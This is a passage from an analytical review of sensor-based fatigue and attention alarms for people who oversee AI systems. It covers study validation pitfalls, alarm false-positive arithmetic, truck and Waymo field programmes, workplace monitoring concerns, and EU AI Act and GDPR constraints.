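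Song, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, tested another combined model in the same kind of simulator. The model was about 15 percentage points more accurate with both signals than with eye tracking alone, and nine points more accurate than with ECG alone. But it detected the largest share of the fatigued periods when it used ECG alone. None of the differences was statistically significant, but that means little because the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five pairs of results, however consistent the advantage.

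### New people

A model can appear to detect fatigue when it has instead learned to tell people apart. Pan and colleagues first split their one-minute samples at random, using 80% to build the model and 20% to test it. Minutes from the same person and scenario, which all had the same rating, could therefore be in both sets. The model classified 83.5% of the test minutes correctly.

They then used cross-person validation, building the model 36 times and each time testing it on the one person left out. Accuracy fell to 59.4%. The model was right 70–80% of the time for a few people, but little better than guessing for some others.

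The choice of measures may partly explain the drop. RMSSD and the average interval between heartbeats were among the measures the model relied on most. RMSSD varies more between people than within one person, so the model may have learned to treat some people's usual readings as signs of fatigue, as happened with the alarm that sounded continuously for overseer P.

Song and colleagues got very different results depending on how they divided their data into training and test sets. They cut recordings from 34 people into five-second windows, with a new one starting every two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared three seconds of data. If 80% of the windows in an unbroken recording are randomly assigned to the training set, about 96% of the test windows will have an immediate neighbour in that set. When the windows were divided at random, the model detected 83% of the fatigued ones. When it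 was tested on people whose data had not been used in training, it detected 23% on average.

Song and colleagues warn that the first figure may be optimistic. The second may be too low, if people who had no fatigued windows were counted as zero. In a further analysis of only the people who had fatigued windows, the model detected 67% of those windows on average, but individual results ranged from 0% to 99.5%. An employer could not know in advance where a new overseer would fall in that range.

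### Calibrating to the individual

People's usual readings differ widely, and HRV may even move in opposite directions in different people, so an obvious remedy is to give the model some data from each new person. In Pan and colleagues' calibration test, accuracy was 53.5% without the new person's data and 79.0% with 30 one-minute samples of it. When Song and colleagues used 30% of each new person's windows, the average share of fatigued windows detected rose from 23% to 40%.

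Both results depend on which samples were used for calibration. Pan and colleagues say in the text that they used each person's first 30 samples, but in a figure caption they call the samples stratified, which normally means chosen to include both alert and fatigued minutes. The first half-hour of a real shift would contain few fatigued minutes to learn from. Song and colleagues drew their samples at random from the whole recording, so some overlapped with the test windows. They recommend calibrating on an earlier, unbroken stretch and testing on what follows.

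Testing on a new day is stricter still. Neither study shows that calibrating on one day would improve an alarm on the next, when the overseer may have slept badly or the glasses may sit differently. In Van Orden and colleagues' tracking study, even models built for one person performed noticeably worse on data from that person's other day.

### What the air traffic control studies tested

Aich and colleagues found the same weakness in research on air traffic controllers. Their August 2026 review covered 34 studies, 20 of which built models to classify or predict states such as fatigue, workload or vigilance. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 100%, but most of the 20 studies tested their models in a simulator on the same people who supplied the training data.

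The highest figures, 98.6% to 100%, came from a test of three brain sensors within the same 41 people. The lowest came from Kamrud and colleagues, who tested their brain-recording models on new people and a different task. The range probably reflects how hard the tests were at least as much as how good the models were. It should also start lower, because Aich and colleagues' table lists Pan and colleagues' model as a cross-person test but gives its 83.5% score from the easier test. Aich and colleagues do mention that the model did markedly worse on unseen people.

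One study in the review comes fairly close to predicting missed errors. Li and colleagues used the eye movements of 26 people to predict when controllers would fail to detect a warning, and 80% of the model's predictions of failure were correct. They tested the model on the same people, in an experiment designed to produce such failures. In a job where failures are rarer, a smaller share of its predictions of failure would be correct.

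Aich and colleagues propose four minimum criteria for a system that is ready for use:

- Researchers have tested it on new people who represent the workforce.
- They have tested it during real shifts.
- They report its sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the threshold that the system would use.
- The design specifies what happens when the system detects a decline.

None of the 34 studies meets all four criteria. Two come closest to meeting the last one, with systems that automatically changed the level of automation when brain recordings crossed a threshold. Both used simulators and models calibrated to the same 12 or 14 people, and neither reported sensitivity or false alarms. The criteria are sensible, but a builder should also compare the system with a simple rule, because a system could meet all four and still do no better than a rule based only on elapsed time.

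### Comparing the sensor with a clock

Employers already use time limits. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. Such a rule costs almost nothing and needs no data about anyone's body, so a sensor is worth using only if it works better than a time limit.

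For a fair comparison, the sensor and the clock must raise the same number of alarms. If the sensor raises 13 in an eight-hour shift, the clock should raise one about every 37 minutes of work. The builder then counts, for each, how many misses came within the agreed time after an alarm.

Eyelid closure and HRV both tend to change as a session goes on, so a sensor may seem to predict missed errors when it is only tracking elapsed time. To check, the builder can first fit a model that uses only the hour of day and the time since the last break, then add the sensor data and see whether predictions for new people improve. If they don't, the system can rely on those two times without the sensor.

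Records of the work itself may be harder to outperform. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, overseers who disagree with the agent less often over time, and overseers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous too, since overseers may disagree less because the agent has improved. But software can record them without a sensor, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, time on task and pauses in typing separated resolved from missed defects more clearly than the heart and eye measures did.

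### How many alarms are true

Accuracy gives little idea of how often an alarm would sound or how often it would be right. Suppose an overseer's attention lapses in 5% of a shift's 96 five-minute windows, or about five windows. An alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would sound in about 13 windows, and be right in about four of them. If both figures were 64%, it would sound in about 36 windows and be right in only about three.

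For comparison, the table also includes an alarm that sounds 13 times at random. A second comparison uses the sensitivity (78%) and specificity (77%) of Pan and colleagues' model after calibration, assuming that it would detect lapses as well as it detected self-rated fatigue.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Lapses with no alarm | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 3.8 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 30% |
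| Pan and colleagues' calibrated figures | 3.8 | 20.7 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 64% sensitivity, 64% specificity | 3.1 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 13 alarms at random | 0.7 | 12.3 | 4.1 | 5% |

The best of these is clearly better than chance, but seven of every ten alarms would interrupt someone who was paying attention. Specificity would have to reach about 96% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity. An alarm that never sounded would again have high accuracy (95% here), so the builder should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

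The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common lapses are, so a figure from an experiment may not hold on the job. In Pan and colleagues' test on familiar people, 74% of the model's alarms were correct. That result implies that about 34% of the test minutes were labeled as fatigued, but they report a share of 5.6% for the dataset. At that share, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 25% of the alarms would be correct.

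An alarm that detects lapses well may still sound before few of the errors an overseer misses. If errors appear at random times and lapses fill 5% of the shift, only about 5% of errors will appear during a lapse. If the overseer misses 20% of all errors, lapses can explain at most a quarter of the misses. The best alarm in the table would sound in the right window for 80% of that quarter and, by chance, for 10% of the other misses. That is about 28% of all misses, although a test against lapses alone would show a sensitivity of 80%.

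### How many shifts the test takes

Real misses accumulate slowly. If one serious AI error appears in each shift and overseers miss 20% of them, collecting 50 misses takes 250 shifts. Suppose the alarm sounded in time before 40 of the 50, a sensitivity of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 0.057, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 11 percentage points. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 246 misses, or 1,230 shifts.

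Even these figures hold only if the misses are independent. If most of the 50 misses come from two or three people, the result mainly describes those people, and the margin of error for a new overseer is wider.

A comparison with the clock can still be inconclusive. For example, the sensor might warn of 40 misses and the clock of 32, including 12 that only the sensor warned of and 4 that only the clock did. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time, so most researchers would not count the difference as significant.

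Planting errors shortens the test considerably. With ten planted errors per shift and the same 20% miss rate, collecting 50 misses takes 25 shifts. If the extra errors made people more watchful and they missed only 10%, it would take 50 shifts, which is still manageable. A sensible plan might be to use planted errors for the main test and then check the alarm against any real misses that are found.

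Individual calibration makes the shortage of misses worse, because a model that learns how one overseer's signals change before a miss must be trained on that overseer's own misses. Without planted errors, collecting enough of them would take 250 shifts, which is roughly a full working year for one person. By then the AI system will probably be making different mistakes.

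## Responding to a warning, and the limits on monitoring staff

Whether an overseer recovers after an alarm and then catches the error depends largely on what the employer has arranged to happen next. The response has to suit what the software has detected. If an overseer has not looked at a particular output, the software can point to it. That is not enough when the overseer's attention is declining, because they may check that output and then miss the next error.

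Drowsiness and failure to look in the right place can occur separately. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* found that shuttle operators were generally alert enough, but often did not look where they needed to for safe operation. They failed to look left in 21% of cases, right in 38% and to the rear in 58%. Over two months of ordinary work, 27% of shifts followed less than six hours' sleep, yet operators reported marked sleepiness in only 1%. A drowsiness alarm would have had very little to detect in this job, but a reminder to check behind the vehicle might often have helped.

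### Pointing to what the overseer has not seen

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested cues that appear only when someone has overlooked a change. Twenty-five military students each commanded a simulated mission to bring a convoy through hostile territory, directing three drones from a mock control room. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range, and the student did not notice within three seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a red box blink. No cue appeared if the student was already looking at the right area.

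Each student did one run with the cues and one without. Twice in each run, the researchers took the student away to do another task, and the student had to make a decision after coming back. Scores out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes.

On average, students scored significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only in those who did the run without cues first. Practice could explain this. Suppose the cues add five points and practice adds another five in the second run. Students who get the cues second then score ten points higher with them. Students who get the cues first score the same in both runs, because they gain five points from the cues in one and five from practice in the other. In that case, the average over both groups is still a fair estimate of the cues' effect. But the cues may instead have helped only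 people who already knew the task, as Jei and colleagues also suggest, and the experiment can't rule that out.

It is also unclear how the cues worked. Students did not decide significantly faster after an interruption when they had the cues, and 88% said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used them unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that many students mistook the messages for part of the ordinary display. One student who remembered them described checking the map after a message about a destroyed drone, then deciding whether to send another.

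The main limitation for someone overseeing an AI system is that the software in this experiment relied on the simulation's record of events to point out changes such as a destroyed drone. When an AI system makes an error without flagging it, the software can identify only the outputs that the overseer has not looked at. It can point to an unopened file or a neglected camera view, but not to the faulty line in a file that the overseer has read. Such a cue also would not have helped the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

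The eye tracker could not be calibrated for two of the 25 students in the run with cues. Someone who has turned away from the screen cannot see a visual cue, so Jei and colleagues are now testing sounds as well.

### Fatigue alarms in trucks

Field trials in trucks give a better idea of what an alarm does over months of real work. An Australian freight company fitted its trucks with cameras that detected when a driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds. Throughout the trial, staff at a monitoring centre checked a three-second video of each fatigue event. At first, neither the driver nor the company was told about these events. Later, the system sounded an alarm in the cab and vibrated the driver's seat. In the last stage, the centre also notified the company, which could speak to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

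| Measure | Silent recording | Alarm in the cab | Alarm and notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events per 1,000 driving hours | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Reduction in events, after statistical adjustment | – | 66% | 94% |

The trial covered 342 trucks and about 80 million kilometres. Only 16 trucks had taken part in the silent stage, but the reductions were slightly larger for those 16 alone, so a change in the mix of trucks does not explain them. In a five-month South African trial of the same technology in 49 trucks, the reduction was 93% when both driver and employer received alarms.

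The alarm itself may not have caused most of the drop in events. It sounds only after a driver's eyes have closed, so it cannot prevent the first event of a trip. Yet the share of trips with any event fell by 65% when the cab alarms began, almost as much as the number of events did. Something that happened before the first alarm of a trip must therefore have caused most of the improvement. Drivers who had set off the alarm once may have slept more before their next trip or stopped earlier. The company may also have changed its rosters or driver management in ways that the data do not show.

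The trial measured closed eyes, not crashes or missed hazards. The alarm's manufacturer paid for the study, employed one of its authors and ran the centre that verified the events. The camera recorded no events when it couldn't track the eyelids, and some sunglasses block the infrared light it uses. Drivers who wore them would have had fewer recorded events without being any more awake, although there is no evidence this happened.

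Even with these weaknesses, the results suggest that before installing an alarm, an employer should decide how a supervisor will respond to it. The response should also differ by type of alarm. *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology* (2024), guidance for transport companies from Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, includes separate procedures for fatigue alerts and distraction alerts. A driver who was falling asleep needs to stop driving, while one who was looking at a phone may need a conversation about phone use.

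### Breaks, handovers and pauses

A break is the obvious remedy for declining attention, and Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour away from the clock. Prendez reviewed 52 studies and identified 18 ways to maintain vigilance. The most sustainable in real workplaces included sleep and breaks, things to eat or drink, meditation or mindfulness, and changes to the task. That ranking reflects what an employer could keep up, not necessarily what restores attention best. Mackworth's break came at a fixed time, so his result does not show that a break works better when an alarm triggers it.

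Requiring a break after every alarm wastes a lot of time if the alarm is often wrong. In the earlier example of 13 alarms a shift, ten-minute breaks would take more than two hours, mostly from people who were paying attention. It would make more sense to start with a quick response, such as asking the overseer how they feel, and to require a break only after several alarms close together.

Someone has to watch the AI system during the break, and a colleague can't take over instantly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes what a driver must do when an automated car signals the driver to take over: notice the signal, interpret it, look back to the road, choose an action, intervene and stabilise the car. A reminder may get the driver's attention but leave too little time to work out what is happening. A fast response can also be clumsy, so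 reaction time alone is a poor measure of whether a reminder worked.

A colleague who takes over six camera views has to go through most of the same steps. If one vehicle is already drifting and the error lasts eight seconds, the handover will probably come too late to catch that error and will protect only against later ones. The tired overseer could stay for a few minutes while the colleague learns which vehicles need watching. In code review, a handover is slower but less urgent, since the colleague can read the change from the beginning.

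Mitchell and colleagues propose planning ahead by splitting long-running tasks between several people and rotating overseers between work with and without AI. Scheduled rotation needs no sensors or data about anyone's body. To be useful, an alarm would have to improve on the schedule, perhaps by identifying days when the usual time between rotations is too long.

Pausing the AI system is different because it can hold back an error even if the overseer does not recover. A coding agent can usually wait ten minutes without much harm, but pausing a moving vehicle would have to include a safe way of pulling over. Mitchell and colleagues also propose "action gating", in which an agent must get explicit verification before a consequential step. An alarm could switch this on for steps that would normally go ahead without approval. But if it produced many extra prompts, overseers might start clicking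 through them, as the Claude Code testers did.

Slowing the AI system down is harder to judge. In laboratory vigils, people detect more when events come slowly, so a slower pace should help someone who is overloaded. But it could make matters worse for someone who is bored, because they would have even less to do. A sensor that cannot distinguish overload from boredom would therefore be no guide to when to slow the system.

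### Checking recent approvals again

When an error does no immediate harm, a second person can review what the overseer approved around the time of an alarm. If the alarm is false, this review takes some of the second person's time but, unlike a break, does not interrupt the overseer.

The earlier hypothetical figures show roughly how much it would help to recheck approvals made during alarms. An overseer who is inattentive 5% of the time, and misses 80% of errors then but 20% otherwise, misses 23% of errors overall. With the best alarm in that example, about 30% of alarms were true, so the overseer would miss about 38% of the errors that appear in periods when the alarm sounds. Someone who rechecked approvals from those periods would therefore find about 1.6 times as many missed errors per approval as someone who rechecked approvals at random. This gain is modest, and random checks also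 cover periods when the sensor fails to detect inattention.

The recheck should cover the several minutes before the alarm, because heart-rate variability responds late to a decline in attention, and the overseer may already have approved several changes by the time the alarm sounds.

A second review also helps much less with some errors than with others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, the success rates were nine in 12 for the refund fault and one in 12 for the Conflicts fault. At those rates, at least one of two people working independently would fix the refund fault about 94% of the time, but the Conflicts fault only about 16% of the time. For faults like Conflicts, a specialist or an improved automatic test would be a better choice than another reviewer with the same blind spot. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend using software to check whatever does not require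 human judgment. They would reserve additional human reviews for consequential actions and audit past decisions to see whether the process needs to change.

### Giving the overseer more to do

If people lose attention because a task is dull, making it more demanding might help. In *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016) asked 12 students to watch a simulated industrial site and press a key when an intruder in military uniform appeared, which happened once every 60 to 90 seconds. After 15 monotonous minutes, the students continued for another 20 minutes, with simulated rain obscuring the scene for three minutes out of every five.

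Average reaction time fell from 4.6 seconds before the rain to 3.65 seconds during it. The students also blinked less and made larger, faster eye movements during the rain. Bodala and colleagues interpret these changes, together with brain recordings, as signs that vigilance had recovered.

The experiment is suggestive at best, because everyone did the dry phase first and may have become quicker through practice. Reaction times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds in the dry phase. The changes in eye movement could be a direct effect of the rain, since people have to search differently when they can't see the scene clearly. Four other people did the session both with and without rain, which is a fairer comparison, but four is too few for a firm conclusion.

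An employer is unlikely to want to hide part of what an overseer is supposed to watch. A separate small task is more realistic, and Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, has used such tasks with its test drivers. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that in the early days of Google's self-driving car project, volunteers who had been told to pay attention often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue. The company concluded that the safest solution was a car that needs no human intervention, but it still needed people to supervise the cars it was testing.

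*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) sets out the company's approach to preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue in its test drivers, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes the main parts. Drivers learn to recognise fatigue and report how tired they feel in regular surveys, which are not meant to measure their performance. If a camera system detects fatigue, it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and send live video to a person elsewhere. Supervisors can give a tired driver a break, physical activity or other work for the day.

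During monotonous stretches, drivers also receive short tasks, such as answering a question about the weather or the road by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A Waymo patent application, Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues (2020), in *Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue*, explains how a system might time them:

1. The car checks how long the driver has gone without interacting with it. In the main example, it issues a task after 20 minutes or ten miles.
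2. A voice asks the driver to press a particular button, such as "volume up".
3. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, or presses the wrong button, the car issues another task.
4. If that fails too, the car can notify a dispatcher, who may call the driver or switch on a video link. It can also sound an alarm loud enough to wake someone.
5. If the driver's responses indicate severe fatigue, the vehicle may pull over.

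The tasks should come before or after a difficult junction, but not while the driver is going through it. Drivers who have recently made mistakes may receive them more often. At 60 miles an hour, a driver would reach the ten-mile limit in ten minutes, so the tasks would come more often on fast roads than in slow traffic.

This design usefully measures what the driver does, without having to interpret a heartbeat. But pressing "volume up" on request shows only that the driver is awake and listening, and a driver can do it while looking at a phone. The patent application deals with this separately, by comparing where the driver looks with where they should look, given the planned route and nearby objects. That comparison would detect a hazard the driver hasn't seen, rather than general fatigue.

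The patent application describes a possible system but does not show that it works. Neither Axios nor CleanTechnica reports how much Waymo's programme reduced lapses. Waymo's safety research lead, Francesca Favaro, told Axios that cameras can help but that technology alone is not the solution. The Australian results, in which a call from the company achieved more than the cab alarm alone, fit this view.

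### How an alarm can do harm

People tend to respond less to alarms after many have proved false, which is known as alarm fatigue. Jei and colleagues cite several studies in which conspicuous visual cues annoyed people or made them perform worse. In the Australian trial and in Waymo's programme, a person could check a video before a manager acted, which protects managers from false alarms. The truck drivers still heard every alarm, including those the monitoring centre later judged false. A human check works best for signs that anyone can see. Closed eyes are obvious on video, but nobody could confirm from a three-second clip of a code reviewer that a change in heart-rate variability meant a wandering mind.

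A silent alarm can also mislead. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human oversees it, whether or not the human improves its decisions. Adding a sensor to monitor the overseer could increase this unearned confidence. In the hypothetical example above, the overseer's chance of missing an error is 23% before anyone checks the sensor and still about 21% when the alarm is silent, so a manager who cut back second reviews because no alarm had sounded would be relying on a difference of about two percentage points.

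Overseers may also learn to avoid alarms without paying attention to the work. Someone whose alarm goes off when a camera view has gone unwatched for 20 seconds could glance at every view and take in very little. A code reviewer could scroll slowly through a file to avoid an alarm for hasty reviews. Mitchell and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The signal could improve every month while overseers missed as many errors as before, so an employer should keep checking it against planted errors.

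The University of Essex raised similar concerns in its EyeWarn project, which is developing a camera-based system for detecting fatigue. At one event, five specialists discussed an imaginary logistics company that uses eye tracking on office staff, warehouse workers and long-haul drivers. They included a legal researcher, a health and safety expert, a technology investor and an Oxford sociologist of technology. None of them was an employee facing such a system, so their views suggest likely objections but are not a record of what workers think.

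They worried that workers would change their behaviour to influence the readings, and that accident rates might fall because people knew they were being watched rather than because detection was accurate. They also feared that age, disability or neurodivergence could affect the readings and lead to unfair treatment. A system that learned each person's normal range might reduce this risk, but would have to collect more data about them.

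The group's most serious concern was blame. An alarm record makes fatigue look like a personal failing, even if the cause is a bad roster or a screen with too many camera views. After a missed error, an employer could point out that the overseer had carried on after the alarm sounded, without asking whether anyone was free to take over. The group thought the data might be most useful for finding patterns and redesigning the work. For example, if most of a team have alarms clustered in the fourth hour of a shift, it is more important to change how that hour is organised than to change any individual's behaviour.

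The specialists would accept limited use in safety-critical work if it had strong evidence that the system works, a clear purpose, good privacy protection and a way for workers to challenge a reading. They opposed unrestricted access by managers and any use for discipline. They also noted that monitoring workers but not managers could seem unfair.

In NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, drivers and company representatives who use fatigue alarms also agreed that nobody should face penalties because they use the technology, since this would discourage its use. They also wanted companies with effective safety management to have more flexibility over shifts and rest breaks. That could be a fair reward for safer work, but drivers would lose out if companies used the alarms to justify longer shifts.

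### What EU law requires and forbids

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Under Article 14, the developer must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires body sensors or limits how long a watch can last. In-Mind calls the Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", because there is limited evidence that human oversight reduces risk in the way the Act assumes.

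As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law came into force six days earlier, postponing them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, the duties will not cover some oversight posts. For example, writing ordinary software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and driverless vehicles mostly come under separate vehicle-safety rules.

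Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The amending law did not remove this ban. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, list emotions such as anger, excitement and satisfaction. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mention systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A drowsiness alarm for an overseer therefore appears to fall outside the ban.

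Attention is less clear, because the recital lists it neither as an emotion nor as a physical state. Recording whether an overseer has opened a file or looked at a camera view infers no emotion, but software that uses a person's face or heartbeat to label them bored or frustrated comes much closer to what the Act prohibits. Its user would probably have to rely on the safety exception. The distinction matters because, according to underload theories, boredom is one of the states a builder would most like to detect. A builder could reduce the legal risk by training the system to predict missed errors directly, without labeling the overseer's state as an emotion.

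A monitoring system can itself be high-risk under the Act if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. From December 2027, such a system would need human oversight of its own, and the employer would have to inform workers and their representatives before using it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to this kind of monitoring, and it gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. Heart recordings can reveal a heart condition, so an employer should expect them to count as health data. Gaze recordings are less likely to have special protection if nobody uses them to identify people or infer their health, but they are still personal data. To process specially protected data, an employer needs one of the legal grounds the GDPR lists, such as a duty under employment law. Consent is a weak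 basis at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

The GDPR also requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need and to limit how they reuse it. They will usually have to assess the risks to staff before monitoring starts. These rules favour a system that processes the raw eye and heart signals on the overseer's own device, deletes them quickly and stores only the times of the alarms. They also make it hard to justify using safety data later in an appraisal. A builder who wants to keep raw recordings to improve the model would need a separate justification and a fixed date for deleting them.
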